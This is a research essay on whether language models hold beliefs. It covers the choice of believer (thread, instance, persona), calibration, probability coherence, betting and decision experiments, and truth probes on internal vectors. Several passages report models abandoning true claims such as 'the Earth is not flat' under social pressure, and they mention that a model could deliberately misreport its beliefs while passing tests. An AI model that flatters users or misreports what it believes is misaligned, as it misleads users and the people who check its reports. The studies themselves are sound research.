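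In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed the term "role play" for what chatbots do. On their simpler description, the chatbot plays one character, like an actor. On their more careful one, it keeps open a whole range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start. A chatbot can claim to have thought of one, answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, and finally name an object that fits them all. But if the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Its answers were consistent, yet there was no object that they were about. (A newer model that writes private notes before it replies could settle on an object there.)

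Comparing a chatbot to an actor lets people say that it "believes" something without saying that anyone really does, just as people can say that Hamlet believes he has seen his father's ghost. The comparison works less well when a company trains a model to play the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, because users rely on that assistant's answers and it is less obvious that there is anything else behind the role.

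In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers returns to the question he had raised about GPT-3. He calls a state a "quasi-belief" if an interpreter can treat it as a belief when making sense of a system's behaviour, and he leaves open whether it is a real belief. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether it is. That is true, but postponing the decision is useful because the question of what has the quasi-beliefs arises either way.

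Chalmers settles on the "thread" as the thing a user is talking to. A thread is a series of "virtual instances", each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers the thread to a single virtual instance because some services switch to another model partway through a conversation, and he wants the user to be talking to the same thing throughout. He rules out the parameters because they are an abstract object, do not change during a conversation, and produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits. He also rules out the hardware, since one conversation may pass through computers in several cities, and each computer may handle many conversations at once.

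Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, prefer the virtual instance because a model stores vectors as it processes each token, and its calculations for later tokens can use them. In Llama 3 70B, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier tokens). Some of the information they carry resembles a plan. When researchers had Anthropic's Claude write a line to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern standing for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over in the middle of the line, it would receive the words but not the stored vectors. It would have to process the conversation again from the start, and might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the second model is a second mind. For a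 representationalist about belief this is a good argument, because a belief has to be a state that the system keeps and uses, and these states are lost when another model takes over.

They then add two candidates of their own, based on characters. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of values and traits that a model returns to in many contexts, such as the helpful assistant. Their "instance-persona" is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. Their "model-persona" is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, in whichever conversation it turns up. The views differ in how they count:

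| The believer is | One conversation, persona changes halfway | One conversation, model changes halfway | Two conversations, same model and persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters | one | two | one |
| The virtual instance | one | two | two |
| The thread | one | one | two |
| The instance-persona | two | two | two |
| The model-persona | two | two | one |

To find out what sustains a persona, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the vectors stored for the model's earlier replies slightly towards the helpful assistant persona. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" with "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After it, the model called itself a language model every time. The persona was therefore partly an internal state that the model carried forward, separate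 from the text of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model.

Memory is the main difficulty with treating the instance-persona as the believer. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually say that Gage was still the same person, though a different sort of man, partly because he kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything stored under the old one. If it were a separate believer, it would have to begin its existence already connected to another believer's past.

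Sarah and Bob would probably not count as personas in this narrower sense. Beckmann and Butlin call such characters roles, and cite evidence that models keep most of their internal signals of what is true even when they convincingly play historical figures. That would make a model playing Bob more like an actor. But they also cite a study in which the signal for truth changed with the persona, so the comparison to an actor may hold for shallow roles but not for deeper changes.

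How much it matters which candidate has the belief depends on the belief. Nearly every character in nearly every conversation will say that Paris is the capital of France, so all the candidates behave as if they believed it, and Chalmers's complaint about the parameters does not apply. GPT-3's answers about the value of science depend on the speaker, so only a character or an instance could have a belief about it. A belief about what a user said five minutes ago can only belong to something that includes the conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* therefore measures how beliefs develop within single instances.

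### Giving way to a user

An instance can also change its answer partway through a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls this a "belief shift" and counts changes in what a model states and in which actions it chooses. It separates cases in which someone tries to persuade the model from cases in which the model has only been reading or doing research. A chatbot that apologizes after a user tells it that it is wrong is an example of the first kind.

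It is sometimes reasonable for a model to change its answer when a user objects. Suppose, as an invented example, that users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. An objection then cuts the odds that an answer is right to a quarter of what they were. A model that was 60% sure of its answer should now be 27% sure and should probably change it, while a model that was 95% sure should still be 83% sure and should keep it. A model that has beliefs should therefore defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones, however agreeable it is in general.

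*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, calls a model "belief-consistent" if it stands by its answers more often when it is more confident in them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) also tested seven models for this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked a question, told the model its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it changed the answer. Separately, they measured its confidence in the first answer, either from the token probabilities or by asking many times and counting how often the answers agreed. A score of +1 means the model stood by its answers more often the more confident it was, and −1 means the reverse.

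With confidence measured by token probabilities, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini 0.88, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.04. On short factual questions it scored −0.89, so it was most likely to abandon the answers it had been most confident in. With the other measure of confidence, it scored +0.64 on the same questions. Because Llama's result depends so heavily on how the experimenters measure confidence, it is weak evidence about whether the model had a settled degree of belief. GPT-4o's scores are better evidence, since they were high on all four sets. All seven models also stood by correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

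Even a model that passes may be responding to the wrong things. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran and colleagues asked models how confident they were in an answer without letting them see that they had already given it, which is impossible with people. Models that could see their earlier answer were more confident in it and less willing to change it, even though seeing it gave them no new information. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) followed models through several rounds of persuasion. When models eventually changed their answer, their stated confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen with each round. The paper suggests that this number may have little to do with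 any stable state inside the model, even though its decline looks like that of a person gradually losing an argument.

The hardest test concerns claims that nobody should give up in conversation. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, start from the idea that some beliefs support so many others that people protect them even when they lose the argument. Few people can refute a philosopher who doubts that they have hands, and they go on believing it. Sokol and colleagues chose five propositions that they expected a believer to protect: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that the capital of Spain is Madrid rather than Barcelona. (They included the last as a well-established fact on which less depends.)

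The experimenters tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each conversation began with the false claim, which the model rejected. The experimenters then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure, including appealing to friendship and trust, arguing that a language model can't really know anything, using the model's own concessions against it, and criticising its way of arguing. They offered no evidence about the claim itself. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement. It did not count as giving way if it admitted that it could not be certain but still affirmed the truth, or if it went along with an explicit hypothesis.

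Every model eventually gave way. The eight models from October 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to sway all of them. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and pointed out the manipulation, but later gave way to sceptical arguments about their own knowledge or to criticism of how they argued.

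The published results do not show how often this happened, so it is hard to judge how serious it is. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run. With 20 turns per run, the model had 100 chances to fail on each claim. If it had a 1% chance of giving way at each turn, independently of the others, it would fail at least once 63% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the turns of one conversation are not independent. The paper is also unclear on whether a conversation stopped at the first failure or continued for all 20 turns. The scoring rule can show that a claim is not completely protected, but not whether the model gave way once or every time, or whether it suspended judgement or declared the Earth flat.

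Sokol and colleagues did not test people in the same conversations, but they predict that people would more often concede the argument and keep the belief, which seems likely for 2 + 2 = 4. But people also say things to please a friend or to end a tiresome discussion, and a transcript would not always show whether they meant them. The same doubt applies to the models. After GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth was flat, it described how ships fade into the distance without dipping below the horizon, but it could have written the same description for a fantasy novel. Post-training also pushes assistants towards agreement, since human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers.

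Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions were not core beliefs of these models under the conditions they tested, but not that the models have no beliefs. Even this narrower conclusion depends on whether beliefs belong to the model's parameters or to an instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. The model rejected the false claim again at the start of each new conversation, so persuasion had changed the instance but not what the parameters contributed. Someone who attributes beliefs to instances can say that the instance lost its belief about the Earth for a bad reason. Someone who attributes them to the parameters would say that the model can be talked into almost anything within a conversation but retains none of it afterward.

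## Whether one degree of belief predicts a model's decisions

People act on their beliefs. If a language model has degrees of belief, they should affect its choices as well as its answers, and the probabilities it states should be consistent with one another.

### Three numbers to choose from

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient who may have kidney disease. An experimenter can get at least three different numbers from the model. If the prompt asks for a single letter, T for true or F for false, the model gives each letter a probability as the next token, say 0.20 for T and 0.80 for F. The model can also write a probability, such as "30%", but like any other text it generates, this may change to "25%" on the next run. Finally, the experimenter can have the model make many choices about the patient and infer a degree of belief from them, as one might infer from a friend's bets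 how likely the friend thinks a horse is to win.

None of these is obviously the model's real degree of belief. Token probabilities can also change for no good reason. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, the probabilities it gave to the options drifted at first, although its own answers contained no new information.

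### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the events she calls 70% likely happen, and so on for other probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this by sorting a model's predictions into ten groups of equal size, from the least to the most confident, and averaging the gaps between confidence and success:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \left|\bar{p}_k - f_k\right|$$

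Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability the model assigns to its predictions in group $k$, and $f_k$ is the share of those predictions that were right. If the average probability in one group is 90% but only 80% of the predictions were right, that group has a gap of 0.10.

They mainly tested Anthropic's own base models, which had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and were similar in kind to the GPT-3 of 2020. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, and the experimenters measured the probability the model gave to each letter. In this format the largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions on which larger models had previously given more false answers. When the prompt listed the options, the larger models no longer did worse.

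Good calibration is only weak evidence of belief. Multiple-choice questions in text are usually followed by the letter of the right answer, so a model could be calibrated just by matching the frequencies in its training text. A program with no information about any statement on a list could also be calibrated if half the statements were true and it gave each a probability of 0.5. And a person can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs.

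Kadavath and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. It was better at comparing answers than at recognizing that all of them were wrong. It did well when given one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

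The model was even worse at judging its own answers, and without examples in the prompt it usually gave them a probability near 50% of being true. Its judgments improved when the prompt included examples or a list of five answers the model had written to the same question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model ranked questions it usually answered correctly above ones it usually missed in 86% of comparisons on trivia, but in only 61% on a story-completion task. Guessing would give 50%. The predicted probability of answering correctly also rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to the question, as it should if the predictions track what the model can answer.

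An assistant that Anthropic had post-trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. That temperature changes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two options, for example, to 0.83 and 0.17. The order of the options stays the same, so the model still distinguished surer answers from less sure ones. But it is hard to say whether its degree of belief in the first option was 0.98 or 0.83.

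In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a later version of their paper on incoherent beliefs, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of models' confidence. They checked how well calibrated each measure was and how well it matched what the models did next.

| Measure of confidence | Average calibration error | Average consistency with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.428 | 0.472 |
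| Stated probability | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than token probabilities but predicted the models' behaviour less well, so someone who chose a measure of belief by calibration alone could choose the wrong one. Calibration also remains a problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, although most could tell which tasks they were more likely to succeed at better than chance.

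### Probabilities that do not add up

Probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 40% and, in another conversation, puts the chance of no rain at 45%. One of the two must happen, but the probabilities add up to only 85%. If the model sold a ticket for 40 cents that paid a dollar if it rained, and another for 45 cents that paid a dollar if it didn't, a customer could buy both for 85 cents and collect a dollar either way.

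Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for failures of this kind in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event separately, then about combinations of the two, and put the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these was

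$$Z = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B)$$

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Their errors followed a pattern psychologists had already found in people. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms came out near zero on average, while those with more plus terms came out too high.

A coherent degree of belief could produce this pattern. On the explanation that Zhu and Griffiths favour, the model has a hidden probability $\theta$ for each event and reaches its answer as if it had drawn $N$ samples using $\theta$ and then moved the result towards the middle. Its average answer is

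$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ determines the strength of the pull. Suppose that $N = 8$, $\beta = 1$, and the hidden probabilities are 0.3 for $A$, 0.2 for $B$ without $A$, and 0.5 for either. These are coherent, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. But the model would state 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50 on average, so $Z$ would be 0.10.

The data don't establish that explanation. Zhu and Griffiths say that a rival theory, based on random noise, fits their results equally well. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would also produce sums that were too high, even without any hidden probabilities. The models didn't do that, but a habit of giving cautious, middling numbers might have a similar effect. The example does show that incoherent statements are compatible with a coherent underlying belief.

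Training can also make a model more coherent, as it did for the small models that learned an artificial language and then trained on their own texts. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson gave similar models a piece of evidence and checked whether they revised their other degrees of belief to fit it.

Bayesian learning sets a standard for such revisions. Suppose a model's degree of belief that Ann is taller than Cleo is 0.8 on the assumption that Ann is taller than Bea. When the model learns that Ann is taller than Bea, its degree of belief that Ann is taller than Cleo should become 0.8. The models roughly met this standard as long as they kept training on their own texts. When the experimenters stopped this training, the models had trouble keeping their beliefs coherent as they learned.

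Betz and Richardson conclude that these models were "epistemic agents" with beliefs that they revised rationally. They also argue that the failures of a particular model such as GPT-3 could never refute their hypothesis, which is only that a suitably trained word predictor can be rational. They are right about this, and a single success is enough to support the hypothesis. But their models never had to choose anything, and on accounts that require beliefs to guide action, a believer needs more than an orderly set of numbers.

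### New evidence

Models that people use have mixed results on learning from evidence. Pal and colleagues gave seven models part of a patient's record and used next-token probabilities to measure how likely each model thought diabetes was. They then showed each model the rest of the record, measured the probability again, and compared it with what Bayes' rule gave from the model's other answers. The average squared difference was 0.06 for the best model, equivalent to a gap of 24 percentage points every time, and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to a gap of 50. Every model except GPT-4o also predicted the real diagnosis less well after seeing the rest of the record.

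In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of having models take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some methods matched the rule almost exactly. With others, the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these methods often did better at the task.

This can happen because Bayes' rule can give inaccurate results when the numbers put into it are wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a model estimates that 10% of patients have a disease and that a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. After a positive test, it should put the chance of disease at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or 17%. If the test is really positive for only 10% of the healthy, the true figure is 50%. A model that answered 45% would contradict its own estimates but be much closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude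 that some of the models' probability estimates about the world are wrong.

Another possibility is that the model is good at judging what a positive test implies but bad at giving a figure for how often healthy people test positive. Its stated numbers would then be poor evidence of what it had learned. But this can't explain the results of Pal and colleagues, because applying Bayes' rule to a model's stated numbers usually gave better predictions than the model's own.

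### Acting on a stated probability

Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The questions had all opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence in an outcome, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance, for example, should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens.

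The models bet on the side their confidence favoured at most 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and in many versions the GPT models bet against it most of the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on something simple like a fair coin, so they were not just bad at betting. Seeing the market's probability might have changed their confidence, but a model that moved partway from its own 70% towards the market's 40% should still have bought the ticket, only with less money. The instructions to bet on their beliefs in a market described as fair may also have confused the models, since a fair market could suggest there was nothing to gain.

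Each model usually took the same side of a bet when the experimenters changed how it should value its winnings, so something fairly steady was guiding the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that the experimenters had measured. Pal and colleagues say their measures may have missed the degree of belief the models act on, or the models may have no fixed degree of belief. They suspect that both explanations are partly true.

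A similar gap appears when a model has to decide whether to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was useful for making such decisions, but that the models mostly didn't use it and kept answering when the penalties were high. Post-training teaches assistants to answer questions, so they may have answered out of habit despite the penalty.

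### What a belief must do for a decision

An experimenter can call a mismatch between a model's bet and its stated probability a mistake only if they know the model's preferences. A person who refuses a good bet, for example, may dislike gambling. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that work for a broad class of roughly rational agents, whatever their preferences.

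One test is whether the stated probability includes everything the model has picked up about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and not in the other 60. If the 40 turn out to have the disease more often than the 60, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out. The other test is whether the model diagnoses the disease more often as its stated probability rises, for example more often at 60% than at 30%.

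The tests must assume that the model's preferences depend only on its action and on whether the patient is sick. If its preferences could depend on every detail of the patient's record, any set of choices would count as rational, and an observer could explain the choices without mentioning beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict form of the first test. The failure was largest for Llama, where adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 15%, compared with about 5% to 6% for the other three. On the second test, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly in the wrong direction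 in one, Llama on a task about fever in children.

The same models' probabilities were often incoherent. For example, a model might say that a patient has a 20% chance of disease, but also that a certain test has a 40% chance of being positive, and that the patient's chance of disease is 35% if the test is positive and 15% if it is negative. The last three numbers imply a chance of 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 23%, not 20%. The models that made good use of their stated probabilities were not always the coherent ones. Like people, an agent can evidently act on a probability even when its probabilities are inconsistent.

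### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder supposed that a model has a single hidden degree of belief about each case, and that every answer reflects it imperfectly, rather than treating any one answer as the belief. They also supposed that an observer who infers this degree of belief from some of the answers should be able to predict the rest. This makes the interpretationist idea of belief, as whatever best makes sense of behaviour, testable by experiment.

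They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a short profile of a real patient, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two groups had the higher average result.

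The model received 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, a choice among five ranges, or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were decisions between two options. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 were framed in one of three ways, using a probability threshold, a bet, or the relative severity of two kinds of error.

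The framings were different versions of the same decisions. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, and take the three questions that correspond to a threshold of 33.3%:

- The prompt tells the model to screen the patient if $p$ is at least 1/3.
- A bet wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. On average it wins $2p - (1-p)$, or $3p - 1$, which is positive if $p$ is above 1/3.
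- Missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Not screening has an expected cost of $2p$ and screening one of $1-p$, so screening is better if $p$ is above 1/3.

A bet that wins $r$ points or loses one has a threshold of $1/(r+1)$. The experimenters also set $r$ to 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief $z$. They assumed that the number a model states varies around $z$ from run to run, and that the probability of choosing "yes" on decision $j$ follows a logit model:

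$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1 - P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Together, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine the threshold, the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to choose "yes" or "no". A larger $\beta_j$ makes the probability of "yes" rise more steeply around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and $\beta_j = 2$, for example, the model chooses "yes" 16% of the time when $z$ is 0.1 and 88% of the time when $z$ is 0.4. With $\beta_j = 10$, it would almost never choose "yes" when $z$ is 0.1 and almost always when $z$ is 0.4.

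They estimated these values from about 80% of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is based on pairs of patients where the model decided to screen one but not the other. The index is the share of these pairs in which the prediction ranked the screened patient higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

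The strongest of the nine models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the domain, and $z$ explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the logit model with more flexible curves. This matters because a complicated enough formula could fit almost any behaviour. Predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two framings, or two domains, and applied it to the third.

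The number a model stated was a good measure of $z$. For the best models, that number alone gave more than 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave together. For example, if the other answers reached a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated number would reach more than 0.86.

Weaker models treated equivalent decisions differently depending on how they were framed. They often required a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the same decision with a stated threshold, which might just reflect risk aversion. These framing effects had mostly disappeared in the strongest models, which used thresholds close to the ones in the instructions.

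### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters counted as a failure. Suppose a model accepts a 2:1 bet only when its degree of belief is above 0.5, although the bet is favorable above 1/3. If the model says an event is 40% likely and refuses the bet, a test that compares the stated probability with the odds will record an inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder's method will estimate the model's threshold as 0.5 and predict the refusal. Both results are correct, because the model bases its decision on its degree of belief but doesn't follow the instructions.

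The same goes for the failures that Yamin and colleagues found. When Smolin and Wilder used $z$ in place of the stated probability, the decisions of the most capable models added little information about the truth beyond what $z$ provided. But Smolin and Wilder had inferred $z$ from all 16 answers, including the decisions themselves, which makes this test easier to pass.

The logit model also doesn't cover whether a language model's probabilities for related events are consistent, which Zhu and Griffiths tested. All 16 questions about a patient concern the same event, and none is about the probability that the patient is healthy, or the probability that the patient has either of two diseases. A language model could have a very useful $z$ for each event and still give inconsistent probabilities for related events.

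Whether the answers come from one conversation also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, where they could take their earlier answers into account, but that probabilities from separate conversations often broke the rules. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question on its own. So did Smolin and Wilder, which makes their success more impressive. But Smolin and Wilder's models wrote out their reasoning before every answer, while Zhu and Griffiths asked only for a number. Pal and colleagues also tested older models, GPT-4o and others of its time, while the strongest model in the later study was GPT-5.6 Terra. Since predictability rose with capability, some of the older failures may be weak evidence about current models.

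### How much depends on the line of reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may reason differently each time, which bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance of it. Smolin and Wilder examined this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had the model write five separate lines of reasoning without asking for a number. They then continued from each line five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

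Answers that followed the same line of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones. The line of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities that a model gave for a single case, though this share doesn't show how large the variance was. In a second experiment, the model was asked all 16 questions after each of 20 lines of reasoning. Answers given after one line of reasoning usually helped predict answers given after a different line, but they predicted other answers given after the same line better.

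These results suggest that the parameters and the description of the case give a model a rough degree of belief, which each instance then refines or changes as it reasons. In the main experiment, a separate instance gave each of the 16 answers about a case, so the hidden number that predicted those answers is better evidence of something the instances shared than of a belief that any one of them formed.

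### What a sceptic can still deny

A sceptic who accepts all of Smolin and Wilder's results could point to a spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, and compared it with the threshold in each question. It would score very well on their test, but few people would say that it has a degree of belief about the patient. An interpretationist can answer, as with the thermostat, that a simpler description already explains everything the spreadsheet does. For a language model that answers plain-text questions about patients, werewolves and survey experiments, nobody has a simpler description that predicts its answers as well as a description in terms of beliefs. But the test does not compare the two kinds of description, and it covers only single decisions about an unknown with two possible values.

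A sceptic can also object that most of the questions mention a threshold, odds or costs, and that the model reasons in writing before it answers. It could write down a probability and apply the rule in the question. That would show a real ability to follow instructions about probabilities, but it would be better evidence of belief if the same $z$ also predicted what the model did when nobody had mentioned probability. The plain decision in each domain comes closest to this. Yamin and colleagues make the related point that a sophisticated enough model could pass their own tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

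Smolin and Wilder did not test GPT-3. They conclude that early language models are not necessarily worth describing as believers, and extrapolating the trend across the nine models they tested suggests that GPT-3 would have scored low. The GPT-3 of 2020 would have been hard to test in the same way. It might have continued a patient's profile with another profile, and its context window would have been too small for a long game of Werewolf. Solved examples in the prompt could have shown it what to do, but the decisions in those examples would also have suggested where to set the threshold.

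## Evidence from inside the model

The hidden degree of belief in Smolin and Wilder's experiment is a number in a formula that an observer uses to predict a model's answers. The model could produce those answers from one stored state or from sixteen separate habits that happen to agree. The difference matters on a representational account of belief, though it need not matter to an interpretationist. Outputs alone can't show which of the two produces the answers, so researchers have examined the vectors that a model computes while it processes a text.

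Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal vectors. Others change something inside the model and see how that affects its output. Both methods need access to the inside of the model, and OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so most of this evidence comes from other models. The most similar are GPT-2 XL, a predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters, and the open models GPT-J and OPT-6.7b, which also predict text from left to right. Applying the findings to GPT-3 means assuming that a model of similar design but more than 25 times the size works in a similar way.

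### Reading truth from the vectors

To build a probe, experimenters collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They feed each one to the model and record the vector of one token at one layer. They usually take a token at the end of the sentence, because earlier vectors can't reflect what comes later. The probe receives the vector without the sentence. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

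$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, the weights $\theta$ were 1 and −0.5, and $b$ was 0. A vector of (2, 1) would give a total of 1.5 and an output of 0.82, while (−1, 1) would give a total of −1.5 and an output of 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to bring the output close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones, without changing the language model's own parameters.

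Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, for example by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning which claims about cities are true.

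Using the best of five layers, Azaria and Mitchell's probe was right about 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. When they showed OPT a few labelled statements and had it label another, it was right only about 54% of the time. The probability OPT gave a whole sentence was no better guide to its truth. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", while the probe gave the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

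The vectors therefore carried information about truth that OPT's answers did not reveal. That does not amount to lying. OPT was a base model, and it may have done badly at the labelling task for the same reasons that GPT-3 did badly on questions without examples. A model can also end up with a false sentence because it generates text one token at a time. GPT-4 continued "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, but few true sentences begin that way. The probe also did less well on 245 statements that OPT had generated. It scored between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and about 71% at best after the experimenters used some of those statements to set a stricter threshold for "true".

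### A probe without labels

A probe trained on labels can only learn what people have labelled true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using logic instead of labels. They turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and recorded a vector for each. The two texts differ in their last word as well as their truth, so the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No", to remove the difference in wording.

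They then trained a probe to give the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

averaged over all the questions. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term penalises that. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04. Nothing in the formula mentions which answer is right, so the method separates the answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored whichever labelling came out better, which means that the lowest possible score was about 50%.

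The ten sets of questions covered facts, but also judgements such as whether a film review is favourable. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The first probe did worst on GPT-J, the only model of GPT-3's type, where it was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for GPT-J's own answers.

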